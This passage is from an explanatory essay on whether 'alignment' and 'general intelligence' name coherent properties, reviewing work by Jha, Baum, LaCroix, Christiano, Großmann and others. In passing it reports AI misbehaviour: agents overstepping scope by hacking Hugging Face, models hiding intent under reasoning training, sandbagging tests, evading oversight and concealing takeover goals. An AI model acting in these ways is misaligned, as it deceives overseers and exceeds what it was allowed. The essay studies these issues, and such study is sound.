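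Where a task falls on the difficulty axis depends on who is attempting it. Dhar and colleagues tie difficulty to the resources a task requires, but counting questions like the one about the egg trays are easy for people and hard for GPT-6 Astra, while the reverse is true of research-level mathematics. If we order tasks by human difficulty, the model's successes look scattered and it scores low on generality. If we order them by difficulty for models like GPT-6 Astra, the same successes are grouped together at the easy end, and an ordinary adult's abilities look scattered.

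## Arguments over what "alignment" refers to

Because alignment is a relation, Jha and colleagues treat each definition of it as an answer to two questions: what is aligned, and with what? Public argument is mostly about the second question, whether a model should match its user's wishes, its developer's intentions or the values of society. People also disagree about what has to match, which could be the answers a model gives, the goals it pursues, or its effects once millions of people use it.

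A word for a relation can still have a single meaning. Oxford is near London and far from Edinburgh, but "distance" means the same thing in both cases because we measure it the same way. Alignment with a user and alignment with society might similarly be one relation with different targets. Or "alignment" might have a different sense in each phrase, as "close" does in "close to London" and "close to a friend".

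### Three concepts

Jha and colleagues describe three concepts of alignment, which differ both in what is aligned and in what it is aligned with.

| Concept | What is aligned | With what | Example of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure locally | The developer's intentions | A model describes a picture inaccurately |
| Social judiciousness | An AI system as people actually use it | An external moral or social standard | A recommendation system makes its users addicted or polarized |
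| Takeover avoidance | The outcome that a highly advanced system works towards | Outcomes that do not involve a takeover | A system hides a long-term goal until nobody can interfere |

Under the task-reliability definition, an AI is aligned if it does what we want, and any output short of the most competent possible counts as misalignment. GPT-6 Astra is therefore misaligned whenever it miscounts eggs. Aligning a system just means making it better at its tasks, so alignment is hard to distinguish from ability.

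Under social judiciousness, a system can do exactly what its developers intended and still be misaligned. The recommendation system may maximize clicks, as they hoped. Jha and colleagues say this kind of harm can come from biased or unreliable training data or from people who use AI for bad ends. These two sources call for different remedies. If facial recognition software makes more mistakes with darker-skinned faces because its developers trained it on too few of them, adding more should help. But the improved software would also be more useful to a police force that wanted to target darker-skinned people.

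Takeover avoidance concerns future systems much more capable than people. Developers might fail to give such a system the goals they intended, and it would then have a reason to conceal its real goals. Jha and colleagues define a system as misaligned in this sense if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". This definition covers more than takeover, since it includes a program that optimizes the spread of spam. Researchers do not yet have generally superhuman systems to test, so as a proxy they look for something like goals or preferences in current models.

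### Can one change have opposite effects?

Jha and colleagues argue that making a system more aligned in one sense can make it less aligned in another. One of their main examples is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. Someone worried about misinformation will want models to hallucinate less. But a model that makes fewer mistakes is more competent, and it may also understand its own situation better, including who is monitoring it. If the model has goals that its developers would reject, it could use this knowledge to evade oversight or to deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Reducing hallucination would then help with social judiciousness but hinder takeover avoidance, unless developers added specific safeguards.

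Nobody has established that reducing hallucination makes models better at scheming, and Jha and colleagues list this as a question for future research. The answer probably depends on the method, because a developer could train a model to answer "I don't know" more often without teaching it anything about its monitors.

The last step is also doubtful. Under Jha and colleagues' definition, takeover avoidance depends on what a system optimizes for, and better information need not change that. Reducing hallucination might therefore increase the harm a misaligned system could do without making any system less aligned. Research priorities can still conflict in this case, which is mainly what Jha and colleagues want to show.

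Their better example is the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Developers can train a model so that this reasoning contains nothing objectionable, which improves the model by the standard of task reliability. But Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that such training can cause a model to hide its intent while it keeps misbehaving. Hiding its intent is a change in the model's own conduct, so one kind of alignment does seem to improve here while another gets worse.

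### Does conflict rule out a single concept?

Jha and colleagues consider the objection that a broader ideal of alignment could include all three of theirs, which they call "simply implausible". Different concepts can be compatible, as red and square are, but they think the ideals of alignment are like red and green, since nothing can be both colors all over. They argue that if an intervention advances one ideal and sets back another, no single ideal can unite the two.

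This is a bad argument, because a single concept can contain conflicting demands. Justice, for example, seems to require both rewarding merit and meeting need. If a university with one scholarship has to choose between the best applicant and the poorest, either choice leaves one of these demands unmet, but few people conclude that "justice" has two unrelated meanings. Even properties that exclude each other can fall under one concept, as red and green are both colours.

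The three ideals may not exclude each other anyway. A translation program that translates accurately, does no social harm and has no hidden goals satisfies all of them. Similarly, a hospital may have to choose between spending money on its roof or its boiler, but it can still have both in good condition. The argument would also prove too much. Better facial recognition can reduce the harm from biased data but increase the harm from malicious use, so by the same reasoning social judiciousness would not be a single ideal either.

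The comparison with justice removes an objection to a single concept of alignment, but it does not show that there is such a concept. Something still has to explain why the conflicting demands belong to one concept. In the case of justice, both scholarship applicants can appeal to what they are due, and the university can ask which award would be fairer overall. It is unclear whether there is a similar question about alignment.

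Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, gives a reason to doubt that "alignment" names a single property. He distinguishes conflicts between values within one domain, such as morality, from conflicts between domains, such as morality, the law and a user's wishes. To illustrate a conflict between domains, he imagines that everyone comes to accept the same moral theory and all AI agents follow it. The Jones family sends one of these agents to do the weekly shopping, and it never returns. It has gone to dig wells and distribute medical supplies instead of doing what the Joneses asked, because the theory requires it to help the people in greatest need.

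Baum's solution is to treat alignment as one relation with several blanks to fill in. We choose an aim, such as ethics or legality, and a particular standard for it, such as utilitarianism. A system's alignment then increases with the proportion of its relevant behaviour that meets the standard. We also specify who judges the system and whether they judge its results or its methods. Suppose Peter asks his AI assistant to book a table at a restaurant, and it succeeds by threatening the manager. Peter has the result he wanted. If he also approves of the threat, the assistant is aligned with him in both result and method, but not with the moral standards of the wider community.

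This makes alignment resemble distance, and Jha and colleagues' concepts fit the pattern reasonably well, since each specifies something to be aligned and a target. But the relation they share captures little. On Baum's definition, two assistants that each violate the standard once in a thousand actions are equally aligned, even if one sent a rude email and the other deleted a company's records. He also leaves open whether "aligned all things considered" describes anything coherent. His definition puts many comparisons in the same form but provides no way to combine them into a single scale.

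Jha and colleagues also reply to the idea of a single ideal by arguing that the disagreements are partly factual. Because almost nobody wants an AI takeover, they infer that researchers who prioritize something else must find a takeover implausible. That is often true, but some people may think a takeover is possible and still prefer to prevent harms happening now. A factual disagreement also does not require two concepts. Two firefighters who disagree about whether wiring or cooking causes more fires can mean the same thing by "fire safety".

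A more modest objection is that the three ideals rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues concede that some work serves all of them. Filtering training data, for example, can reduce both social harm and the risk of takeover without much reducing a model's performance. But they think that even outside testing, which looks useful to everybody, can fail if auditors check whether a model can copy itself when the real concern is demographic bias. This shows that the concepts differ, but not that they conflict. Jha and colleagues add that anyone who believes the ideals mostly go together needs to argue for it. Anyone who believes they often conflict needs to do the same, and the paper gives examples of conflict without measuring how common it is. "Aligned" may still be a useful summary.

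### A family of problems

Peli Grietzer and Tushita Jha made an informal version of this case in a 2024 essay, *The Problem With the Word "Alignment"*, which Jha and colleagues describe as a precursor to their own. Grietzer and Jha thought that talk of "the alignment problem" merged at least six problems:

- preventing AI agents from taking over
- making AI's reasoning intelligible to people
- getting AI to solve problems as specified
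- protecting human agency
- teaching AI agents what people value
- securing good long-term outcomes for society

Each of these is what some people mean by "the alignment problem". Grietzer and Jha objected that treating one of them as central assumes a controversial theory of how the others depend on it.

They were especially critical of the view, which they associated with a research group at Berkeley in the late 2010s, that an advanced AI agent either has human values or is motivated to take over. Giving agents human values would therefore prevent a takeover and also be more or less enough for a good future. If that were true, alignment would come close to having a single cause.

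Grietzer and Jha gave two reasons to reject the Berkeley view. People can be caring and helpful to their friends without knowing everything their friends value, so complete knowledge of human values may be unnecessary. An agent could also understand human values without caring about them, so knowledge may not be enough. Neither reason is decisive. Friends already have a lot in common, such as an aversion to pain, and usually have limited power over each other. A defender of the view could also say that having human values includes caring about them, so an agent that merely understood them would not have them.

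A family of problems can concern a single property. Controlling floods involves forecasting rain, building embankments and persuading people to move, even though the height of a river is a single quantity. Similarly, the second problem on the list, making AI intelligible, could help people discover whether a system is aligned, but intelligibility doesn't seem to be part of what alignment is.

### Aligned for whom, and can anyone tell?

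*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses a framework from economics in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates a task to an agent, such as an employee, who may have different goals and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. LaCroix argues that when the agent is an AI system, misalignment can arise along three axes. On the objectives axis, the system's formal objective may fail to capture what the principal wants. On the information axis, the principal may be unable to observe or verify what the system does. On the principals axis, different principals may want different things.

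LaCroix gives the example of a police force that tries to reduce crime by using software to predict where crime will occur. The software learns from records of past arrests, which partly reflect where the police have been. Police make more arrests in heavily policed areas, so the software sends more officers there, and they make still more arrests. The software's formal objective is a poor substitute for the real one of reducing crime. Developers, police and residents also have different information about the system, and the residents it affects most have the least power to correct it. LaCroix calls the axes orthogonal because fixing a problem on one does not guarantee improvement on the others, though in practice problems on different axes often make each other worse.

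LaCroix concludes that a system can be well aligned relative to one principal and misaligned relative to another. He calls complete alignment, for all relevant principals and along every axis, "incoherent for sufficiently complex systems". "Impossible" would be a better word, since "a meal that everyone at the party likes" is a coherent description even if the guests' tastes conflict so much that no meal fits it. LaCroix thinks that narrow systems with few direct stakeholders can lend themselves to complete alignment, and discusses AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The idea of complete alignment therefore makes sense, but a chatbot that serves millions of people is unlikely to achieve it.

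The information axis is harder to accept as part of alignment. LaCroix thinks a system with a perfectly specified objective may still not be aligned, because people cannot effectively monitor it. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, AI safety researcher David Krueger calls the question of whether we can tell that a system is trustworthy "the assurance problem", and considers it separate from alignment and potentially much harder. An accountant can be honest even if nobody else can read the accounts. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. On LaCroix's view this counts against the model's alignment, while on Krueger's it only makes that alignment harder to verify.

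Krueger's distinction is the better one, because without it we could not say that a system was aligned but nobody knew it. But LaCroix is right that missing information can cause bad behaviour as well as conceal it. An agent with excellent intentions may do the wrong thing because the principal never told it what mattered.

### Targets that move

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues, more radically, that alignment is not well defined. People sometimes call a system misaligned because it departs from a specified target, and sometimes because its actions turn out to cause harm. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2000 while doing just what its users intended. If transformers later contributed to severe social harm, would the system have been misaligned all along? Großmann thinks we should judge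 it against a target fixed in advance, much as negligence law considers what a person could have known at the time. Otherwise almost any bad result can be called "unintended" afterwards, and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure.

But fixing a target in advance is difficult too. Someone has to choose it, find out what people want, and adjust when their wants change. Even a narrow target requires judgment. When researchers tried to remove gender stereotypes from a language program, they had to decide which associations were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning. They deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Others have suggested aligning AI with whatever principles a fair process produces. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but points out that people would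 then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

This is good evidence that "human values" is a poorly defined target, but it does not show that alignment itself is poorly defined. Großmann accepts that some narrow targets can be explicit, such as a list of actions an agent may take. Nor does a changing target make alignment poorly defined. Whether a train is on time depends on the timetable, which railways change every year, but we can still say that a train was late last Tuesday.

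A more serious problem is that AI systems may also influence their own targets, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". For example, a chatbot might become more aligned with its users partly by changing what they want. Similarly, a railway could make every train on time by rewriting the timetable each evening to match the actual arrivals, but passengers would have no reason to care. Measuring the chatbot against its users' original wishes would avoid this problem, but would also ignore any changes of mind they had for good reasons.

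### Intent alignment as a core meaning

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known narrow definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He wrote that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." People now usually call this intent alignment. It covers A's motives but not its knowledge or ability. A human assistant who misunderstands an instruction, or fails to foresee a side effect, can still be trying to do what the employer wants. Learning more about the employer would improve the assistant's work without making the assistant more aligned.

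Christiano gives the example of an assistant who thinks H likes apples and goes out to buy some, when H actually prefers oranges. He intends "trying to do what H wants" in what philosophers call the de dicto sense, meaning that the assistant aims to do whatever H wants, so the phrase is true of this assistant. It would be false on the de re reading, that H wants the particular thing the assistant is trying to do, because H does not want apples. Christiano accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but thinks it would include less urgent problems that probably need different methods.

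Unlike task reliability, this definition separates alignment from ability. It also covers much of what worries people about takeover, because a system that is trying to do what its operator wants will not knowingly seize power against the operator's wishes. And it explains why a well-meaning mistake and deliberate sabotage seem different even when they do equal damage. But it covers much less of social judiciousness, because an AI can sincerely try to help someone who wants to do harm.

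Krueger draws a similar distinction between getting a model to do what we want and getting it to want to do what we want. His example is GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, which was trained only to predict text and did not reliably follow instructions. If someone wrote a list of fruits with their French names and stopped after "Apple", GPT-3 would probably supply "Pomme". It could already translate, and further training mainly made it do so on request. This is good evidence that a model can be able to do something without being willing to do it. It is weaker evidence about wanting, and Krueger puts "wanted" in quotation marks when he describes how the model learned to act.

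Even the narrower term "intent alignment" has more than one meaning. Christiano uses it to describe what a system is trying to do, while Krueger uses it for an AI that "behaves as intended". A system that tries to carry out an instruction and fails is intent-aligned in Christiano's sense but not in Krueger's. Krueger contrasts intent alignment with value alignment, in which the AI acts in accordance with a person's values. *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* discusses alignment with the short-term wants of particular people.

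### What counts as trying?

Christiano admits that his definition is "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI. He rejects the idea that a system must be trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded, and gives humans as a counterexample. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but plenty of people use contraception, so it would be wrong to say that all humans are trying to have as many descendants as possible.

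Others think researchers attribute mental states to models too readily. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language. In one experiment it discusses, researchers showed models records of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models could often tell, and the researchers called this "evaluation awareness". But answering a direct question about a record is different from recognizing a test while working on it. The paper also questions whether a model has intentions of its own, since a user can prompt it to play many roles.

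That criticism has less force when a model's written reasoning shows that it recognizes a limit and then ignores it. In 2026 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their skills. Großmann quotes one of them as writing that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so it should continue. Whatever it means for a machine to have intentions, the agent does not seem to have simply misunderstood what its operators wanted.

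We can also give "trying" a practical meaning without settling what goes on inside the system. Suppose we tell the assistant that H prefers oranges. It should put the apples back if it was trying to do what H wants, and if it keeps buying them, it had some other aim. The test needs many versions, including some that give the system no sign it is being checked, because a system with other aims could behave well under observation.

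Even then, we might not be able to rank assistants on a single scale by how hard they try. One assistant might work hard on important requests and neglect small ones, while another might handle small requests carefully but occasionally ignore an important one. Which assistant is trying harder to do what H wants depends on how we weigh the requests. Christiano expected his definition to correspond to some more precise concept that "cleaves reality at the joints", but thought this might not become clear until the field had made significant progress. The definition alone gives little reason to believe this prediction.

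### What does the user want?

Christiano considers "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying". It could refer to H's instruction, the purpose behind it, or what H would choose after further thought. When Andon Labs told Claude Opus 5 to make more money than its rivals, the model pursued that instruction very effectively, and it withheld refunds. If the owner of a real vending-machine business would have wanted that, the model was aligned with its owner. If not, it may have misread the owner's wishes, which Christiano would count as a mistake, or ignored them, which he would count as misalignment.

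A system could often find out what a user wants by asking. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) starts from the observation that language models seldom ask about users' requests, even though the requests are often ambiguous. On Christiano's definition, an aligned AI would decide whether to ask by considering how much the choice matters to the user, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. An AI that fails to ask could therefore have poor judgment or not care what the user wants, and a single conversation is rarely enough to tell which.

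Sometimes a person has no settled wish for an AI to discover. Someone who asks for a more "professional" report may only work out what that means after seeing several drafts. *Alignment Games* (2026) treats this kind of alignment as something people and AI keep negotiating as they work together, rather than a fixed property of a model. Christiano could reply that H still wants help in reaching a decision, and that an aligned AI would try to give it. This is reasonable, but the AI will then influence what H ends up wanting, so it could satisfy H's wishes by changing them to match what it does.

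Wants also differ from needs. OpenAI has written about detecting "a misalignment between the model's responses and the user's needs" when a person seeking advice becomes steadily more upset during a conversation. A user who wants reassurance may need to hear that a plan is dangerous, and a model that only reassures that user would satisfy the want but not the need.

Finally, Christiano's definition makes alignment a matter of a system's motives, but whoever uses it has to decide who H is. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano first said that an intent-aligned AI is "trying to do what you want it to do". He then spoke of what "we" want, and described an AI working at cross purposes to humanity as a typical failure. These descriptions are equivalent only if you, we and humanity want the same thing.

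People disagree about what an AI should be aligned with. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) favours "robust reasonable compliance" over love of humanity. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues for aligning AI with democratically determined values, and warns that achieving intent alignment first could increase the risk of catastrophe. Under Christiano's definition, an AI that sincerely tries to do what a dictator wants is fully aligned with its operator, but making it more obedient would not help the people the dictator rules.

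## Whether the terms say only what is absent

It is easier to give examples of misalignment than to define alignment. A model might lie to its user, sabotage a task, disable a monitor or flatter someone into a bad decision. Narrowness is also easy to illustrate: Deep Blue could only play chess, and a spam filter can only sort email. Perhaps "aligned" just means having none of the faults on some list, and "general" just means not being narrow in any of the listed ways. In that case, neither word would name a property that a system could have more of, because the absence of these faults or limits is not a further property.

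### Austin on "real"

The British philosopher J. L. Austin gave an account like this of the word "real" in lectures published after his death as *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962). *Wittgenstein and Austin on 'What is in Common'* (Al Zobi, 2014) sets it out in detail. We usually understand a negative term through the positive one, as we need to know what "red" means to understand "not red". Austin thought "real" worked the other way round. Calling something "a real duck" adds nothing to calling it "a duck" except to rule out a toy, a picture or a decoy. He called "real" a "trouser-word", after the old joke that the spouse in charge wears the trousers, because we understand the word through what it rules out. He said the same of "directly", since seeing something directly just means not seeing it in a mirror, through a periscope and so on.

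The faults that "real" excludes depend on the kind of thing being described and on the conversation. Austin therefore thought that any search for a characteristic common to all real things was "doomed to failure", but he did not think the word was ambiguous. As Al Zobi explains, "real" has the same general function each time, but knowing that function is not enough to work out what a speaker means on a particular occasion.

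Bynoe's *Austin & 'Reality'* describes a magician who asks a member of the audience to confirm that a hat is perfectly ordinary. The volunteer turns it over and agrees, but has confirmed very little without knowing whether a false bottom, a hidden rabbit or something else would make the hat *not* ordinary.

A word can have an opposite and still say more than what is absent. The philosopher Roland Hall, whom Al Zobi quotes, contrasted "bare" with "red". Anything red all over is not green, but we can explain "red" without mentioning green, whereas we can explain "bare" only by saying what is missing. Austin himself, in a passage quoted by The Grice Club (2010), accepted that "intentionally" rules out "unintentionally" but held that it also has a positive meaning.

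In the main reply to Austin, *'Real'*, Bennett (1966) argued that Austin had confused the reason for using a word with what makes a statement true. Someone might say "a real dog" because the listener could be thinking of a stuffed dog, a statue or a dog in a dream, but in every case the statement is true if the animal is a dog.

Bennett is right about "a real dog", but only because the noun "dog" supplies the test. The noun "model" doesn't supply a test for "aligned", because a misaligned model is still a model. "Aligned" is more like "proper" in "a proper theatre". Austin grouped "proper" with "real", but Bennett objected that a makeshift theatre may still be a theatre, so "proper" picks out one kind of theatre. Similarly, "aligned" is supposed to pick out one kind of model, and "general" one kind of intelligence, so someone who uses these words still has to explain what the kind is.

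### Are "aligned" and "general" like "real"?

Neither Austin nor these commentators discuss AI, so they might not accept applying the account to "aligned" and "general". *Sociology and Hacking's Trousers* (2022) describes a precedent from another technical dispute, in which the philosopher Ian Hacking applied the account to the question of whether the entities in scientific theories are real. For some scientific realists, the answer depends on whether an entity has causal powers that people can manipulate. Asking what "not real" means in a particular dispute can therefore lead to a good positive test.

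People often use "aligned" the way Austin thought they used "real". After a test for deception, "the model is aligned" may mean that it did not deceive anyone. After a search for offensive language, it may mean that the model used none. A bank might call its customer-service chatbot aligned because it gives no unauthorised financial advice. Much like the magician's volunteer, a listener who hears only "the model is aligned" does not know which fault has been ruled out.

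But some definitions of alignment describe what an aligned system is like. Christiano defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, which we can explain without listing any faults. Jha and colleagues distinguish three concepts, but they describe an aligned system only when defining task reliability, where it is a system that does what we want. They define social judiciousness and takeover avoidance by describing only misaligned systems, so we learn just that an aligned system does not worsen undesirable social trends, in the first sense, or optimize for undesirable effects, in the second.

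"General" is much less like "real", at least when it refers to breadth. We call Deep Blue narrow because it can do few things, so "narrow" is the word that depends on an absence. If engineers enabled Deep Blue to translate French and diagnose engine trouble, it would become more general, and we could say so without listing the ways to be narrow.

The argument from absence is stronger against "AGI" when the term names a status that a system either has or lacks. People often deny that a model is an AGI by naming something it cannot do, such as count eggs reliably or remember last week's lesson. If developers fix one fault, critics can name another. "AGI" then means little more than "a system to which none of these objections applies", and forecasting AGI means forecasting that critics will run out of objections. To forecast something more definite, people have to say in advance which objections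 count.

### Positive and negative alignment

Jha and colleagues use "positive alignment" to mean having the properties we want and "negative alignment" to mean lacking the properties we do not want. They express both as formulas about acts. Let D*a* mean that the system does act *a*, and W*a* that its developers want it to do *a*.

- Positive alignment: for every act *a*, D*a* → W*a*. If the system does something, its developers want it done.
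- Negative alignment: for every act *a*, ¬W*a* → ¬D*a*. If its developers do not want something done, the system does not do it.

These are equivalent by contraposition, the rule that "if P, then Q" is true exactly when "if not Q, then not P" is true. In the same way, "every whale is a mammal" is equivalent to "nothing that isn't a mammal is a whale." So a negative definition of alignment need not have less content than a positive one.

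Jha and colleagues point out that, in practice, checking that a system performs a fixed task is often easier than checking that it avoids every possible fault. A tester can find out whether a model translates 200 chosen sentences correctly by reading the translations, but would have to consider every act in every situation to find out whether the model ever does anything unwanted. A developer may therefore improve a model's performance on the fixed task without noticing that it has become worse in some other way. For example, Jha and colleagues write, a model trained to score better on mathematics may also hallucinate more. They report that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than GPT-4.5 on a test of facts about people.

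Positive and negative alignment are equivalent as Jha and colleagues formalize them, but neither formula requires a model to be useful. A switched-off computer satisfies both, since it never does anything unwanted. To require usefulness, we need the converse, W*a* → D*a*, which means that the system does whatever its developers want done. This third condition is not equivalent to the other two, because a switched-off computer fails it. A translation exercise samples the third condition.

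### Flourishing as the missing content

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that alignment should include much more than the absence of faults. They compare alignment research to psychology, which for most of the twentieth century concentrated on mental illness rather than on what makes a life go well. They say existing safety work similarly leaves a large range of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe". A model could stay within that range while flattering its users, distracting them or giving quick answers that teach them nothing.

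Laukkonen and colleagues also argue that listing harms becomes harder as systems gain autonomy and can do more. Developers end up dealing with each harm separately, sometimes only after it has occurred. A model with positive aims might behave well in situations that no rule covers. They suggest that such aims could also help a model avoid many faults at once. If so, the faults would have something in common after all, but this is a hypothesis for experiments to test.

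Laukkonen and colleagues also think it is easier to specify what a model should *not* do, because people can agree that it should not help build a bomb without agreeing on what a good life is. Jha and colleagues seem to disagree, since they find wanted behaviour easier to check, but they have fixed tasks in mind, such as a mathematics test, while Laukkonen and colleagues are thinking of human flourishing. In both cases, the narrower requirement is easier to check or state, whether it is an aim or a prohibition.

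Their definition of positive alignment has two parts. The system must remain safe and cooperative, and it must actively support human and ecological flourishing in a way that respects different values and lets users decide what flourishing means for them. The first part is largely the familiar list of things to avoid. The content of the second depends on what flourishing is, and Laukkonen and colleagues describe four families of theory:

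- hedonic theories, on which it consists of happiness
- conative theories, on which it consists of getting what one wants, including what one would want if better informed
- objective list theories, on which some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them
- perfectionist theories, on which it consists of developing virtues and other human capacities

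They decline to choose among the four, so the positive content is another list, and its items can conflict. An honest review of someone's first novel may increase the writer's knowledge but reduce their happiness. A model that gives honest reviews and one that gives kind reviews would each better support a different part of flourishing, and the definition does not determine which is more aligned. Letting users decide helps, but then positive alignment requires different behaviour for different users.

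Laukkonen and colleagues reply, in effect, that the parts of flourishing support each other. Virtues help people achieve worthwhile goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. If this usually happens, "flourishing" could be a useful summary even though it covers several things. Their proposal also gives "aligned" some positive content. A model that helps its users learn, keep their friends and reach their goals is better than an idle one, but because it provides several goods rather than more of a single good.

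### The empty signifier

A more severe criticism is that "alignment" has no settled meaning at all, positive or negative. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) takes the phrase "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. An empty signifier is a word that unites people with different aims because it has no fixed meaning, so each group can supply its own. In Laclau's theory, this also gives power to whichever group's meaning prevails. Few people object to aligning AI with human values, but the agreement may last only until someone has to say which values, and that quickly becomes a question of whose values to choose.

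Politicians can use "real" in the same way. Bynoe discusses one who called a referendum result a "victory for real people". Everyone would like to be a real person, but in the speech the phrase mostly meant people who agreed with the speaker.

Developers have to give "alignment" some meaning when they train a model, because they need data about which answers are better. Kirk and colleagues classify the ways of collecting this data by two choices. Researchers can ask raters about a broad goal, such as quality, or about named traits, and they can define their terms in detail or let the raters decide what the terms mean.

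| | Broad goal | Named traits |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers define the terms | OpenAI asked which summary was best and explained what makes a summary good | Google named traits including safety and wrote detailed guidelines for them |
| Raters interpret the terms | A public website asked which of two answers was better | Anthropic asked for helpful and harmless answers and mostly let raters decide what that meant |

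One group of researchers left the meaning of alignment almost entirely to raters, asking them how far an edited answer had improved "in terms of alignment with human values". All these projects produce what could be called alignment data, but a high score means something different in each. Disagreement between raters looks like error when researchers define the terms, but it may be what the researchers want to study when raters interpret the terms themselves.

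"Empty" is too strong a word for "alignment" as researchers use it, since each dataset gives the term some content. Kirk and colleagues also expect people to agree more about extreme cases than marginal ones. Hardly anyone would call a model aligned if it tried to kill its users. Such clear cases of misapplication show that the term has some meaning, but agreeing on them does little to help a developer decide how a model should discuss abortion. The criticism applies much better to slogans such as "aligned with human values", which imply that someone has already made the choices in the table.

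### Misalignment as a catch-all

"Misalignment" can become a catch-all for anything that goes wrong, partly because the term has no settled meaning. Großmann traces this to the word "intention", which can refer to an instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result that the user would have endorsed. After an accident, one can nearly always find one of these that the system did not satisfy. There is also no obvious date after which a bad consequence stops counting as misalignment.

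Großmann's remedy is to specify the target of alignment beforehand. Suppose a factory owner tells an AI purchasing agent never to spend more than $500 on one order without permission. The agent buys a $450 part that later breaks and ruins a machine. The purchase caused harm, but the agent was aligned with the spending limit. If the agent then spends $600 without permission on a part that works perfectly and saves the owner a lot of money, it is misaligned even though nobody is harmed. An investigator who finds damage would therefore still have to check whether the agent broke the limit before calling it misaligned.

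A target written in advance will usually leave something out. If the agent buys stolen parts for $300, it has respected the limit, but most owners would be appalled. Negligence law, Großmann's model for handling such gaps, works without listing every careless act in advance. Similarly, we can ask whether the owner would have objected to the stolen parts if the agent had checked first. This leaves room for argument, but we still aren't judging by results, because the answer doesn't depend on whether the police find out.

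### Closed and open lists

A term defined by what is absent can still have a precise meaning. For example, a prime number is a whole number greater than 1 with no whole-number divisors except 1 and itself. We can confirm that 97 is prime by checking that 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide it, because if it were a product of two smaller whole numbers, one of them would be less than 10.

"Aligned" can be almost as definite when the list of faults is fixed. If a company decides that its agent must not overspend, delete files outside one folder or email customers without approval, then "aligned" means that the agent does none of these things. Alignment in this sense can also come in degrees, contrary to the argument about the empty drawer, because a drawer with one spoon is closer to empty than a drawer with twenty. An agent that overspends less often than another and breaks the other two rules equally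 often is more aligned. When each agent does better on a different rule, we need weights to compare them, as with test scores.

Closing the list also makes testing informative. If an agent never overspends in 1,000 independent trials that resemble its actual work, the company can be 95% confident that it would overspend in fewer than about 0.3% of such cases. The company could instead list the *permitted* actions and have other software block everything else, which excludes an unlimited number of acts without naming them. However, an agent permitted to send emails could still send a fraudulent one.

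No number of trials can show that an agent is free of every possible fault, because the tester doesn't know what to look for. Großmann cites a proof that a finite set of observations cannot, in general, certify that a system will meet an alignment target across an open-ended range of situations. That is a worst-case result about verification, and a system might be aligned even if nobody could prove it. But when the list of faults is open-ended, there is also no settled fact about what the proof would have to show.

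An open list causes no such trouble if a rule determines what belongs on it. A number can fail to be prime in infinitely many ways, but one rule covers them all. Christiano's definition is an attempt at such a rule for alignment. Under it, an act counts against an AI if the AI was trying to do something other than what its operator wants. We could apply this rule to a kind of sabotage nobody has thought of yet. The phrase "undesirable societal trends" gives much less guidance, so two people could agree about every harm AI has caused so far and still disagree about whether the next one belongs on the list.

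## Comparisons with strength, health and other everyday words

Many ordinary words cover things that can vary separately. Someone can have a powerful grip and weak legs, or healthy lungs and a bad back, yet we call people strong or healthy without first agreeing on a list of tests. Defenders of "general intelligence" cite such words to argue that critics hold the term to too strict a standard. Critics compare it instead to words such as "better", which nobody takes to name a single thing. Alignment is usually compared to health and family life.

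### Concepts as bundles of correlations

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends the word "intelligence" in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He writes that concepts are "bundles of useful correlations". For example, saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he could lift heavier weights, squeeze harder, beat her at wrestling and so on. We say "stronger" because there are too many of these claims to list, and they are almost certainly either all true or all false.

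Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger are harder to compare, since Tyson might win at boxing while Schwarzenegger lifted more. Alexander thinks anyone who called Tyson "objectively stronger" would be reifying strength. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven. Alexander therefore defends strength and intelligence as useful summaries that allow a partial ranking of people, but he concedes that neither puts everyone on a single scale.

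He also says what would prove him wrong. If arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither helped anyone win fights, "strength" would be a worthless concept. To show that intelligence passes this test, he notes that scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, have a correlation of 0.72. The correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands is 0.76. (A correlation of 1 would let us predict one score exactly from the other, and a correlation of 0 would give us no help.)

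A correlation of 0.72 allows for brilliant writers who are hopeless at mathematics. Alexander mentions that the chess champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. He thinks this is both surprisingly low for the best chess player in the world, since many professors score higher, and surprisingly high for someone picked out only by his chess.

### A parody and its critics

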